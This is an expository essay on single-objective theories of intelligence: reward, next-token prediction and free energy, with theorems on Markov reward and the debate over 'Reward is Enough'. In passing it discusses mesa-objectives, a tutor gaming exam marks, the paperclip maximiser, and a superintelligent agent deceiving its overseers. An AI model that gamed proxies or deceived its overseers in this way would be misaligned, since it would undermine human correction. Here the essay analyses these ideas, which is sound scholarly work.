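# Reward maximisation, next-token prediction and free-energy minimisation as the single objective of intelligence

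## What it would mean for intelligence to have one objective

Several theories in AI and neuroscience propose that intelligence comes down to optimising a single quantity. Most other accounts list abilities, such as perceiving, remembering, planning and using language. A single-objective theory explains these abilities as means of raising or lowering its one quantity. The three main candidates are reward, predictive accuracy and free energy. Reward comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error, and is a number that the agent receives at each step and accumulates over time. Predictive accuracy comes from language modelling, and is how well a model predicts the next piece of data. Free energy is an upper bound on how surprising an agent's observations are under its own model of the world. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*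 (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) traces how free energy passed from statistical inference into an account of how the cortex responds to stimuli, and then into a general principle of intelligent agency.

A squirrel breaking into a bird feeder can be described as maximising reward, reducing prediction error or minimising free energy. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, admires how squirrels get in whatever obstacles people put in the way (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, 2026). On his account the squirrel is after food, and he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "Maybe the reward has to do with getting nuts" (*Richard Sutton*, 2025). Predictive processing is a theory of the brain that Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, traces mainly to the philosopher Jakob Hohwy. On this theory, the squirrel's brain keeps predicting what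 it will see and feel next and correcting the errors, and the leap succeeds because its predictions about the branch and feeder are good. On the free-energy description, the squirrel is keeping itself within the states it expects to occupy, and an empty stomach is a departure from them. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) illustrates the same idea more neatly with a creature that expects a body temperature of 37°C, finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

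All three descriptions fit the squirrel's leap, so a film of it would not show which one is right. They may not even contradict each other.

### The agent, its policy and its return

All three descriptions involve an agent interacting with its environment in a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, a partial and noisy reading of the true state of the world, and chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state, partly because of the action and partly by chance. If $x_t$ is the observation and $a_t$ the action at step $t$, the history up to step $t$ is $h_t = (x_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, x_t)$. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid h)$, is a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action from the history.

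Many agents also have a *world model*, an internal means of predicting what will happen, including the results of their own actions. The model can be wrong. Levine imagines a pizza drone with a friendly goal that sets the pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the delivery address.

Reinforcement learning adds a *reward* $r$ at each step. The usual objective is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, often with a discount on later ones:

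$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \ldots$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the squirrel can eat an acorn now, for a reward of 1, or work at the feeder and collect a reward of 2 three steps later. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the feeder is worth $2 \times 0.9^3$, about 1.46, and the squirrel should go for it. With $\gamma = 0.6$ it is worth about 0.43, and the acorn wins. Because rewards can lie a long way off, many agents learn a *value function*, which estimates the return still to come. Sutton's illustration is chess. Taking a piece is not winning, but it raises the estimate of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move.

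This framework does not specify what earns reward, so people can agree that a squirrel maximises reward and still disagree about what its goal is. Sutton calls the reward function "arbitrary". *Reward is Enough*, the 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton that sets out the strongest version of the view, suggests that the squirrel might maximise survival time or reproductive success, or minimise pain. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes these possibilities as a sign that multiple objectives are everywhere.

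### Surprise and the cost of a wrong model

Prediction and free energy both use *surprise*, which here means minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, surprise is measured in bits, so an event of probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, an event of probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain event has none. Surprise depends on the model as well as the event, so a hawk's appearance may have a surprise of 3 bits for one squirrel and 10 for another that gave it a lower probability.

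Suppose that each morning at the feeder brings one of four things: nothing (probability 1/2), another squirrel (1/4), rain (1/8) or a hawk (1/8). A model with exactly these probabilities has surprises of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and weighting each by how often it occurs gives an average of 1.75 bits. That is the *entropy* of the mornings, and no model that has only these frequencies to go on can do better in the long run. A cruder model gives all four events a probability of 1/4, so its surprise is 2 bits every morning, come rain or hawk. Its average surprise on the data is its *cross-entropy*, 2 bits, and the 0.25 bits it pays above the entropy are the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For true probabilities $r$ and a model $s$,

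$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, s) = \sum_z r(z) \log \frac{r(z)}{s(z)}.$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model and data match. Its value can change if the two are swapped. The divergence is 1 bit per toss when the model treats a two-headed coin as fair, but infinite when the model is certain that a fair coin will land heads.

Next-token training, the first stage in making a language model, reduces this quantity. The model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next, and training lowers its average surprise over a large body of human writing. That average is the *cross-entropy loss*. As Levine points out, it equals the entropy of human writing, which the model cannot affect, plus a KL divergence, so training lowers the KL divergence. A language model that has had only this training is a *base model*.

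Return depends on what the agent does, whereas cross-entropy loss in next-token training is computed on text that already exists, and no output of the model changes the token that follows. An animal can lower its surprise either by improving its model or by going where its model already predicts well. Theories of *active inference*, in which perception and action both minimise free-energy quantities, cover both routes. For action, they add a *goal distribution*, which gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. If it gives "fed" a probability of 15/16 and "hungry" 1/16, then the surprise under this distribution is 4 bits for being hungry and about 0.09 bits for being fed, so an agent that acts to lower its expected surprise will look for food.

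### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that intelligence is the optimisation of X can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

Sometimes the claim that intelligence has a single objective, X, means that a learning process that optimises X hard enough, in a rich enough environment, is sufficient to produce intelligence. X is then the *training objective*. This leaves open whether another objective would also be sufficient, and what the resulting system is like inside.

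Sometimes the claim that intelligence has one objective, X, means that an observer can describe whatever an intelligent system does as optimising X. This makes X a *descriptive objective*. Gottwald and Braun distinguish "as if" interpretations, which use an optimisation procedure only as a tool for arriving at an agent's behaviour, from mechanistic ones, which hold that the agent actually carries out the steps of the procedure when it reasons. The descriptive claim requires only an "as if" interpretation.

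The most demanding version is the pursuit claim: the system itself represents X and acts to achieve it. X is then a *pursued goal*.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Their "base objective" is the criterion by which a learning process selects a system. Their "behavioral objective" is the one the system's behaviour appears to optimise, and their "mesa-objective" (from a Greek word for "below") is the one the system uses in its own optimisation. Only an optimiser can have a mesa-objective, and they count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans and scores them against an explicitly represented objective. They concede, however, that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives.

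Their example of something that fails the test is a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself runs no search. It still has a behavioral objective in the trivial sense that anything does, because it perfectly maximises a function that scores 1 for doing what a bottle cap does and 0 for anything else. A description claim can therefore be true of every object and still be uninformative.

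Human evolution shows that the three senses can differ. To a first approximation, natural selection has one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which means success in passing on one's genes, partly through relatives. Fitness is therefore analogous to a training objective. The brains that resulted can plan, but few people plan to raise the frequency of their alleles. They want food, company and warmth, and some decide not to have children, so fitness is neither what they pursue nor a good description of what they do. (AI systems show a similar gap. Levine notes that an agent that learned from a reward often does not go on to seek that reward.) Vamplew and colleagues extend the point about motives to single nutrients. Taste receptors, internal signals from ingestion and detectors of the blood's concentration all help to set how much an animal values salt at a given moment. On their account,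 reproduction emerges from the satisfaction of many such drives, and the organism need not represent it as a goal.

They count this as evidence against a single objective. It is strong evidence against the claim that organisms pursue fitness, but it is fairly consistent with the training claim, since selection on one criterion did produce human intelligence. Even the training claim needs some caution, because what raises fitness changes with time and place, and Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

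The published formulations are hard to classify. "Reward is Enough" says that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", which reads like a description, but it also recommends reward maximisation as a route to artificial general intelligence, which is a claim about training. Sutton's older reward hypothesis, the subject of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), is that all that people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a received reward. This is a claim about goals, so someone could accept it and still deny that reward explains intelligence.

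People also confuse these senses of "objective" in conversation. When Patel suggested that a language model's goal is next-token prediction, Sutton replied that this is not a goal because predicting tokens does not influence them. The two statements are compatible, since Patel was describing a training objective and Sutton meant a goal that a system pursues by affecting the world.

### What one objective would explain

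"Reward is Enough" lists the abilities that reward is meant to explain: knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation and general intelligence. The list alone doesn't explain why these abilities should occur together or how much of each an agent should have, but an objective would. In Chen's retelling of the squirrel example, storing nuts takes motor control, memory, perception, knowledge and social intelligence, and each serves the single aim of reducing hunger.

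An objective also determines how an agent should trade one ability off against another. A squirrel that watches for hawks has less time at the feeder, and a list of abilities that includes perception doesn't specify how long the squirrel should watch. An agent that maximises return should watch until another second of watching would lower its expected return. Vamplew and colleagues accept that perception involves a trade-off of this kind, but see no reason why it should be linear or stay fixed.

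The evidence that would count against a single objective depends on the claim. The claim that training on one objective is enough to produce intelligence would be weakened if a system did extremely well on that objective but lacked the abilities it was supposed to bring, or if some ability appeared only when designers added a separate signal for it. Defenders can always reply that the training was too short or the environment too poor, so they need to state in advance how much training and how rich an environment would be enough.

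The description claim has the opposite problem, because a theorist who chooses the reward after watching the behaviour can fit any behaviour. The claim becomes informative when the theorist fixes an objective beforehand, keeps it simpler than the behaviour it is meant to explain, and uses it to predict behaviour in changed conditions, such as what the squirrel will do after someone greases the pole.

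Success in familiar surroundings is weak evidence for the pursuit claim, because many possible goals coincide there. For example, sweetness and nourishment usually occur together. An experimenter has to offer one without the other, or find out how the brain represents each, to learn which of them an animal works for.

### Comparing rival definitions

Part of the dispute is about which concept of intelligence to adopt, and Chen approaches it with a method that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap devised for the concept of probability. Carnap thought a scientific replacement for a vague everyday concept should be judged as more or less satisfactory than its rivals, rather than as right or wrong. His criteria were similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science and, less importantly, simplicity. Chen applies these criteria to six definitions. Chen finds reward maximisation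 simple but hard to use for comparing people with machines, since a person may care more about enjoying a puzzle game than about the score. Defining intelligence as adaptation to the environment would count bacteria as intelligent. Prediction does best because it is simple and easy to test, but it ranks two people who foresee rain as equals even if only one takes an umbrella, and it would count a weather-forecasting system as intelligent. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction. Some of these assessments look unfair. Chen faults reward for favouring the child who eats a marshmallow at once over the child who waits and gets more, but that objection applies to reward taken step by step. Return, which adds up rewards over time, favours waiting if later rewards are only mildly discounted. Chen also treats free energy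 as a form of internal reward, which merges two of the candidates before comparing them. The umbrella objection to prediction is harder to answer. If a forecast has to be useful before it counts as intelligent, accuracy alone cannot be the objective, and a defender of reward will say that the objective was always the benefit.

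## Reward maximisation and the claim that reward is enough

Sutton's 2004 *reward hypothesis* holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising some reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose the *reward-is-enough hypothesis*, which is about abilities rather than goals. It holds that an agent that maximises reward in a rich environment will have the abilities that make up intelligence, because it needs them to get the reward.

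The reward hypothesis and the claim that reward is enough do not imply each other. Even if no reward could express some goals, a squirrel that maximised an ordinary reward, such as being well fed, might still become very clever. Conversely, a reward can express the goal of keeping still, but nobody would expect maximising it to produce language. The reward hypothesis becomes more ambitious when combined with the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Michael Bowling, John Martin and colleagues note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that together they would mean that solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

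### Which goals a reward can express

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories. Because chance affects which history occurs, they define these preferences over lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every history. The environment limits which lotteries the agent's policy can produce, but it is not part of the goal. They look for a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest transition (the most recent observation and action). They let the discount vary between transitions so that one theorem covers discounted sums, undiscounted sums and tasks that end.

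Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice. *Completeness* requires an agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires a squirrel that prefers acorns to berries and berries to bark to prefer acorns to bark. *Independence* requires the same squirrel to prefer a coin toss between an acorn and a walnut to the same toss between a berry and a walnut, however biased the coin. *Continuity* requires that there be some bias at which the squirrel finds a toss between an acorn and a piece of bark exactly as good as getting a berry for certain.

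John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these four conditions exactly when there is a utility function $u$, a number for each history, whose expected value ranks the lotteries correctly. That already gives a reward of sorts. At each step, pay the agent the amount by which that step raised the utility of its whole history:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by the transition $t$. The payments add up to the utility of the final history (counting the empty history as zero), so maximising their sum satisfies the preferences. But whoever computes the payment has to remember everything that has happened so far.

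The remaining condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes the need for memory. It concerns what happens when the same event $t$ comes before two possible futures, $A$ and $B$. In terms of utility,

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. The event may shrink the difference between the two futures, but it may not change the comparison in any other way. Suppose that $\gamma = 1$, the event is a minute's wait on a fence, and the futures are a feast and a scrap. One coin toss gives the squirrel either the feast after a wait or the scrap at once. Another gives it either the feast at once or the scrap after a wait. The squirrel should be indifferent between the tosses, since it is equally likely to wait in both and must not care which meal the wait delays. (A squirrel that discounts does care, because delaying a feast costs it more than delaying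 a scrap. The general form of the axiom weights the lotteries to allow for this.)

The condition excludes goals in which an earlier event reverses the preference between later outcomes. A squirrel might prefer a nut to a drink, but prefer the drink if it has just eaten something salty. No value of $\gamma$ fits that reversal unless the squirrel observes its own thirst.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when some Markov reward and discount reproduce them. The preferences determine the discount, and they determine the reward apart from its scale. Picking $\gamma = 0.99$ out of habit therefore changes the goal. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for constructing the reward and have published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

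Given the theorem, the dispute is about whether the axioms hold, and some of them are open to doubt. Completeness rules out having no view on how justice compares with mercy, which is different from thinking them equally good. Psychologists have also found that people's choices break the rules of rational choice in many ways. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so someone who chooses inconsistently may still have a coherent goal. That distinction is fair, but they presume that people can state all their goals rationally, which a sceptic about the reward hypothesis would question.

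The theorem also does not show that every agent with a goal is pursuing reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats rewards as a notation for goals. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions that produce the same preferences express the same goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but distinguishes open-ended evolution from the pursuit of a fixed objective. A bacterium swims towards food and regulates its salt, temperature and acidity within one lifetime, but the goal these activities are supposed to serve operates across generations. The reward hypothesis is about agents with objectives, so it may not apply to evolution.

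### A task with no Markov reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. One of them needs only two states and two actions, and can be illustrated with a squirrel that goes back and forth between an oak and a beech, burying or eating a nut at each tree. Its keeper wants it to bury at one tree and eat at the other, but doesn't mind which is which. A Markov reward can depend on the tree and the action, so the keeper has four numbers to choose: $b_1$ and $e_1$ for burying and eating at the oak, and $b_2$ and $e_2$ for the beech.

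| At the oak | At the beech | Acceptable? | Reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| bury | eat | yes | $b_1 + e_2$ |
| eat | bury | yes | $e_1 + b_2$ |
| bury | bury | no | $b_1 + b_2$ |
| eat | eat | no | $e_1 + e_2$ |

For bury–eat to beat bury–bury, the keeper must give more reward for eating at the beech than for burying there, but for eat–bury to beat eat–eat, the keeper must do the opposite. No choice of rewards meets both conditions, and discounting doesn't help because all four policies visit the same trees at the same times.

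The keeper's preference about what the squirrel should do at the beech reverses depending on what it did at the oak, which the axiom of temporal γ-indifference forbids. Including the squirrel's last action in the state solves the problem. The keeper can then give a reward of 1 whenever the squirrel does the opposite of what it did at the previous tree, so that both acceptable patterns earn the most reward.

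The same thing happens on a grid when the task is to keep moving in any single direction and the state records only the agent's position. Abel and colleagues also describe a different failure, in which the one acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two policies. Bowling and colleagues don't accept a preference between them as a goal, because both produce identical histories.

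Abel and colleagues can work out whether a task of this kind has a Markov reward in any finite environment. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with weights given by how often, after discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality, and a linear-programming routine either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. They tried this on batches of 200 random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward, and the number of such tasks rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks aren't a sample of the goals that people have, so the experiment can't show how often a designer would run into the problem, but it does show that the two-tree task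 is not an isolated case.

### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Vamplew and colleagues object that agents usually have several objectives and that a single number can't represent every way of trading them off. The usual method multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a squirrel can spend the day at an open feeder (10 units of food, 0 of safety), in a thicket (0 and 10) or in a hedge (4 and 4). If the weights add up to 1, the hedge always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5. But a squirrel that judges each day by the lower of its food and safety amounts should choose the hedge.

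The squirrel could also toss a coin each morning to choose between the feeder and the thicket. It would then average 5 of each, which is better than the hedge if its trade-off applies to averages. If the trade-off applies to each day separately, the hedge is still best, because half the coin-toss days have no food and the other half are dangerous. In that case, the squirrel's preferences are over histories and satisfy the four classical axioms, so a reward can express them if the state includes the day's running totals.

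If the trade-off applies to averages, the preferences break independence. Judged by the lower average, the hedge (4) beats the feeder (0). Mixing each half and half with the thicket reverses the order, because the feeder mixture averages 5 and 5 while the hedge mixture averages 2 and 7. Bowling and colleagues find the same problem in constrained objectives, such as making a taxi as fast as possible while keeping its expected energy use below a limit. Using a larger state can't solve this problem. People set limits on averages, so I count these as real exceptions to the reward hypothesis, unless the limit is only a stand-in for something about actual outcomes.

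Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic goals, in which one objective has absolute priority and another serves only to break ties. An animal that gave safety absolute priority over food would refuse any amount of food if getting it added the slightest danger. This violates continuity, but it's a weaker counterexample because hardly anything alive behaves that way.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of the point about weights. If a Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as some combination of several objectives, then a weighted sum of the objectives also gives that order. They require the reward to rank every policy correctly, including the bad ones. A weaker test would only require the reward to make one chosen policy the best, and a reward like the bottle cap's could do that for any fixed rule without randomness.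 They prefer the stricter test because learning in a complex environment rarely reaches the best policy, so a useful reward has to rank the mediocre ones correctly.

Skalse and Abate have a similar result about risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this with a utility that flattens out as the return grows, such as its square root. The guaranteed 5 then has a utility of about 2.24, and the gamble averages about 1.66. But the value of a further 5 now depends on what the agent already has. It adds about 2.24 for an agent that has nothing, and only about 0.68 for one that has 11. A Markov reward is the same every time a given transition occurs. They prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a return that equals any of the standard risk-averse utilities of another reward's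 return on every possible trajectory.

This doesn't quite contradict Silver and colleagues' claim that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, because in their set-up the environment can use the entire history to produce the reward.

An instruction such as "always be *able* to return to the start" is difficult for a different reason, which is that a reward depends on what the agent does, while the instruction concerns what it could do. For any one environment, a designer can list the states from which there is a way back and penalise all the others. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in every environment, unless the instruction doesn't really depend on the environment. Adding the agent's past to the state doesn't fix this, because the missing information is about how the environment works. A reward that used a model of the environment would fix it, but a designer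 who wants the agent to learn in an unfamiliar environment doesn't have such a model.

### The price of a larger state

The standard reply to most of these counterexamples is to enlarge the state, and often the addition is small. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and is still waiting. Adding one yes-or-no feature to the state makes this reward Markov. For attitudes to risk, it is enough to add the running total of reward. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that once the state includes this total, a policy that looks only at the enlarged state can reproduce the results of any policy that uses the full history. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) needs one extra number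 per objective to combine objectives that discount the future at different rates.

Without such a shortcut, the state has to hold the whole history, and the number of possible states can grow as the number of original states plus the number of actions, raised to the power of the history's length. For ten states, four actions and a history of ten steps, that is 14^10, or about 290 billion. An agent would hardly ever meet the same state twice, so it would learn very little from each visit.

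Someone also has to determine what the agent should remember. According to the coffee paper, earlier methods added the right features offline, using complete knowledge of the environment and the reward, which a learning agent doesn't have. The paper's algorithms let the agent learn these features from experience.

If the state may contain anything, the reward hypothesis reduces to the claim that goals satisfy the four classical axioms. That is a substantial claim about rationality, but it has little to do with a signal that an agent receives and learns from. The version that matters for reinforcement learning requires a state small enough to learn with, and whether such a state exists depends on the task.

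### The argument that reward is enough

None of this refutes the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which doesn't require a reward for every goal, only that maximising some ordinary reward calls for intelligence. Silver and colleagues' first example is a squirrel that stores nuts. It needs social intelligence, for instance, to bluff about where the nuts are so that other squirrels don't steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness has to recognise dirty utensils despite clutter and glare, follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and encourage small children to make less mess.

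Silver and colleagues grant that a designer can get any behaviour by rewarding it, for instance by rewarding an agent each time it identifies an object correctly. But they claim that these abilities appear without being rewarded directly, and that many different rewards would produce much the same abilities. Even a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might lead an agent to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting corporation. They reject prediction as an alternative objective because it provides no principle for choosing actions, and free-energy minimisation because they think it cannot be directed at an arbitrary goal such as checkmating an opponent.

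The argument has three premises:

1. In a rich environment, getting the most reward takes many abilities.
2. An agent that maximises reward there has whatever abilities that takes.
3. Learning by trial and error can produce such an agent.

The claim that a reward maximiser has the abilities it needs to maximise reward is close to true by definition, at least for abilities that show in behaviour. Abel and colleagues leave open whether reward also produces the right kind of cognition behind the behaviour. The claim also implies that an agent has to learn if the knowledge needed for all the lives it might lead exceeds its memory. A person born in the Arctic, for example, needs to know about ice and polar bears, and one born in Africa about savannah and lions. The rest of the argument depends on the environment and on learning, and critics have mostly challenged those parts.

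### How much the environment explains

A squirrel in a cage with a full bowl is never hungry and needs hardly any of the abilities on the list, so the premise about environments depends on what "rich" means. If a rich environment is defined as one in which high reward takes many abilities, the premise is trivially true. Silver and colleagues avoid this by using the natural world as their example, which makes the premise an empirical claim about that world.

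But bacteria also live in the natural world, and they reproduce extremely well without language or planning. A defender can answer that bacteria do well but don't *maximise* anything, and that a bacterium able to farm and build would leave even more descendants. I think that answer is right, but it means the pressure towards general intelligence comes from the gap between doing well and doing as well as possible. A learning process might stop long before it closes that gap.

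Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, objects that the whole argument is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. Roitblat compares this to Molière's doctor, who explains that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. The objection holds against the claim about intelligence in general but is weaker against the claims about particular abilities, because nobody defines memory or bluffing as reward maximisation. If keeping a squirrel fed requires such abilities, that is a real discovery.

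Roitblat's related objection, that anyone can think of a reward for an ability after the fact, is harder to answer. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this objection to some evolutionary explanations. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the triangular spaces between the arches. The spandrels look designed for their mosaics, but they exist only because arches that meet leave gaps. Some human abilities may also be by-products. Such an ability would be a counterexample to the statement that every ability *subserves* reward, but not to the training claim, which requires only that the ability appear.

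Vamplew and colleagues test the claim against each ability on the list. They agree that a scalar reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, and even for some forms of language, since reward-maximising agents have developed their own linguistic structures. They doubt that it accounts for a speaker who wants to persuade someone without losing that person's trust. They also argue that an agent that has only ever seen one reward has no basis for adapting when the reward changes, whereas an agent that tracks several objectives separately can switch almost at once. Silver and colleagues would call that the wrong test, because they use "generalisation" to mean coping with new situations in one long life under one reward. But people take on new goals, and an account of general intelligence ought to cover that ability.

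### Where the reward comes from

Silver and colleagues say little about which reward to use, since they expect intelligence to be robust to the choice. This leaves out where an animal's reward comes from. A squirrel's brain, for example, has to construct one from signals such as taste, pain and blood chemistry. Vamplew and colleagues point out that dopamine, the obvious candidate for a universal reward signal, seems to track the difference between expected and actual reward, and that the value the brain puts on food rises with hunger. They take the changing relative weights of drives as evidence against a single objective. I don't find that very persuasive, because a single reward can vary with hunger if hunger is part of the state.

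Their better point is that knowing a squirrel "maximises survival" gives an engineer no reward signal to build into an agent. Silver and colleagues suggest that evolution, by selecting for reproductive success, supplied both the newborn brain and an internal reward, from which the animal then learns by trial and error. On that account, the squirrel's internal reward is already the product of a very long search. Reward may be enough for an animal that has inherited a good reward signal, but the thesis then needs a second optimisation to explain the inheritance. Both sides accept that selection on one criterion produced that inheritance, so they disagree mainly about how to build an artificial agent.

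### Whether trial and error can find it

Silver and colleagues call their claim about learning a conjecture and offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. If a robot gets its reward only after making twenty two-way choices correctly in a row, and it chooses at random, it would need about a million attempts on average, or roughly 120 years at one attempt an hour.

"Reward is enough" argues that an agent can learn from more than the reward itself. It can learn from changes in its value function, build a model that predicts observations and use it to plan, or watch other agents. These all help, so the claim is that reward is enough as the agent's objective, not that it is the only signal the agent learns from. Some knowledge can't come from the agent's own trial and error, such as a newborn gazelle's knowledge that it has to run from the first lion it meets.

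Roitblat argues that reward can only select among options that already exist, so a mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar. This is true of the mouse's body but too strong a claim about behaviour, because a few elementary actions, such as the legal moves that make up every good chess opening, combine into an enormous number of sequences that no one has ever performed.

Roitblat's more serious charge is that the representations built into a learning system or experiment can already contain much of the solution. In the 1980s David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. Lachter and Bever showed that the way the sounds were encoded already contained the information the network needed. They called such assumptions TRICS, for "the representations it crucially supposes". Roitblat finds them too in behaviourist experiments,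 where pigeons pecked at a lit key even without a reward, and in AlphaZero, the board-game program that Silver and colleagues cite as evidence. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a board position as input, a probability for each move as output and a method of searching through moves, so it never had to discover that it was playing a game.

This is a good objection to the phrase "tabula rasa", which AlphaZero's developers used. It counts for less against *Reward is enough*, which allows for innate knowledge and says only that its share shrinks in richer and longer-lived environments. The disagreement is about proportions. Roitblat thinks that most of the intelligence lies in setting up the problem, and that a general agent would have to invent its own representations. The reward-is-enough thesis would be hard to defend if a person always had to do that step.

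### The Era of Experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues against relying on human text, which by then was the largest supply of ready-made representations. It credits language models with a breadth that earlier reinforcement learning agents never had. Those agents excelled in simulators with one precisely defined reward, but didn't progress to open-ended problems. Training on human data gave language models their breadth but also limits them, because an agent that imitates people can't go far beyond what people know. The paper gives the example of an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem by spirits, and notes that people reached better ideas by testing the old ones against the world.

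Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn mostly from their own experience instead. These agents would operate in one long stream of events, whereas today's assistants mostly handle short conversations. They would interact with the world through sensors and software as well as dialogue, and could reason in ways that don't resemble human thought. An early example is AlphaProof, a program for proving theorems. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. The much larger number of generated proofs supports Silver and Sutton, but people had supplied the formal language and the first examples, which gives some support to Roitblat.

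The essay's main addition to the 2021 argument is an account of where rewards come from. Silver and Sutton distinguish human prejudgement, which rates an action before its consequences are seen, from *grounded* rewards, which measure those consequences. An expert who reads a cake recipe and rates it is prejudging, and an agent that learns from such ratings can't discover a recipe that the expert wrongly dislikes. People can also give grounded rewards, for example by eating the cake and reporting how it tasted. Other grounded rewards include heart rate, exam results, carbon dioxide levels and profit.

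"Welcome to the Era of Experience" restates the "reward is enough" thesis more cautiously, citing "an argument" that a single grounded reward signal, optimised very effectively, may be sufficient for broadly capable intelligence. But it adds that a single fixed signal doesn't seem to suit an AI that people want to steer towards their own goals. It therefore sketches a reward function that is itself a neural network. If a user asks to get fitter, for example, the network combines heart rate, sleep and steps into one number for the agent to maximise, and the user's satisfaction then adjusts the network. Optimisation therefore happens at two levels, with grounded signals at the lower level and human feedback at the upper one.

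Silver and Sutton anticipate the objection that they have given up on the single reward. In a footnote, they suggest treating the human feedback as the one overall reward and the changing network as an internal reward that serves it. Like the reply about enlarging the state, this keeps the single-reward description by expanding the system to include whatever didn't fit. From day to day, the agent still maximises a mixture that somebody has to keep adjusting.

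Silver and Sutton also offer this adjustment as an answer to a worry about safety. Vamplew and colleagues had noticed that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Silver and Sutton reply that people could correct a bad reward when they see signs of trouble, before the paperclips use up the Earth's resources, though they don't promise perfect alignment. A grounded signal such as exam results can drift from its purpose. For example, a tutor that maximises a student's Spanish marks may teach to the exam and neglect the language, but a user would probably notice and complain. This kind of correction works only while people can tell what the agent is doing, and Vamplew and colleagues warn that a superintelligent agent might have both the motive and the skill to deceive its overseers.

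## Next-token prediction, compression and understanding

Silver and Sutton expect a system that imitates human writing to stop improving near the limits of what people know. Defenders of next-token prediction disagree, because predicting a text can take more knowledge than writing it did. Some of them also think training on prediction alone is enough to produce intelligence, since a network can predict the world's text very well only if it models the world the text describes. Their case starts from the exact result that a better predictor is also a better compressor.

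### From surprise to file size

A language model gives a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token after reading the earlier ones:

$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the surprise of the text is the total of its tokens' surprises. The cross-entropy loss is that total divided by the number of tokens:

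$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

AI companies usually calculate loss with natural logarithms, so a loss of one bit is reported as about 0.69. They often call the loss *log-perplexity*, as Raschka does in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), because it is the logarithm of perplexity. A loss of 0.91 means a perplexity of e^0.91, or about 2.5, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens.

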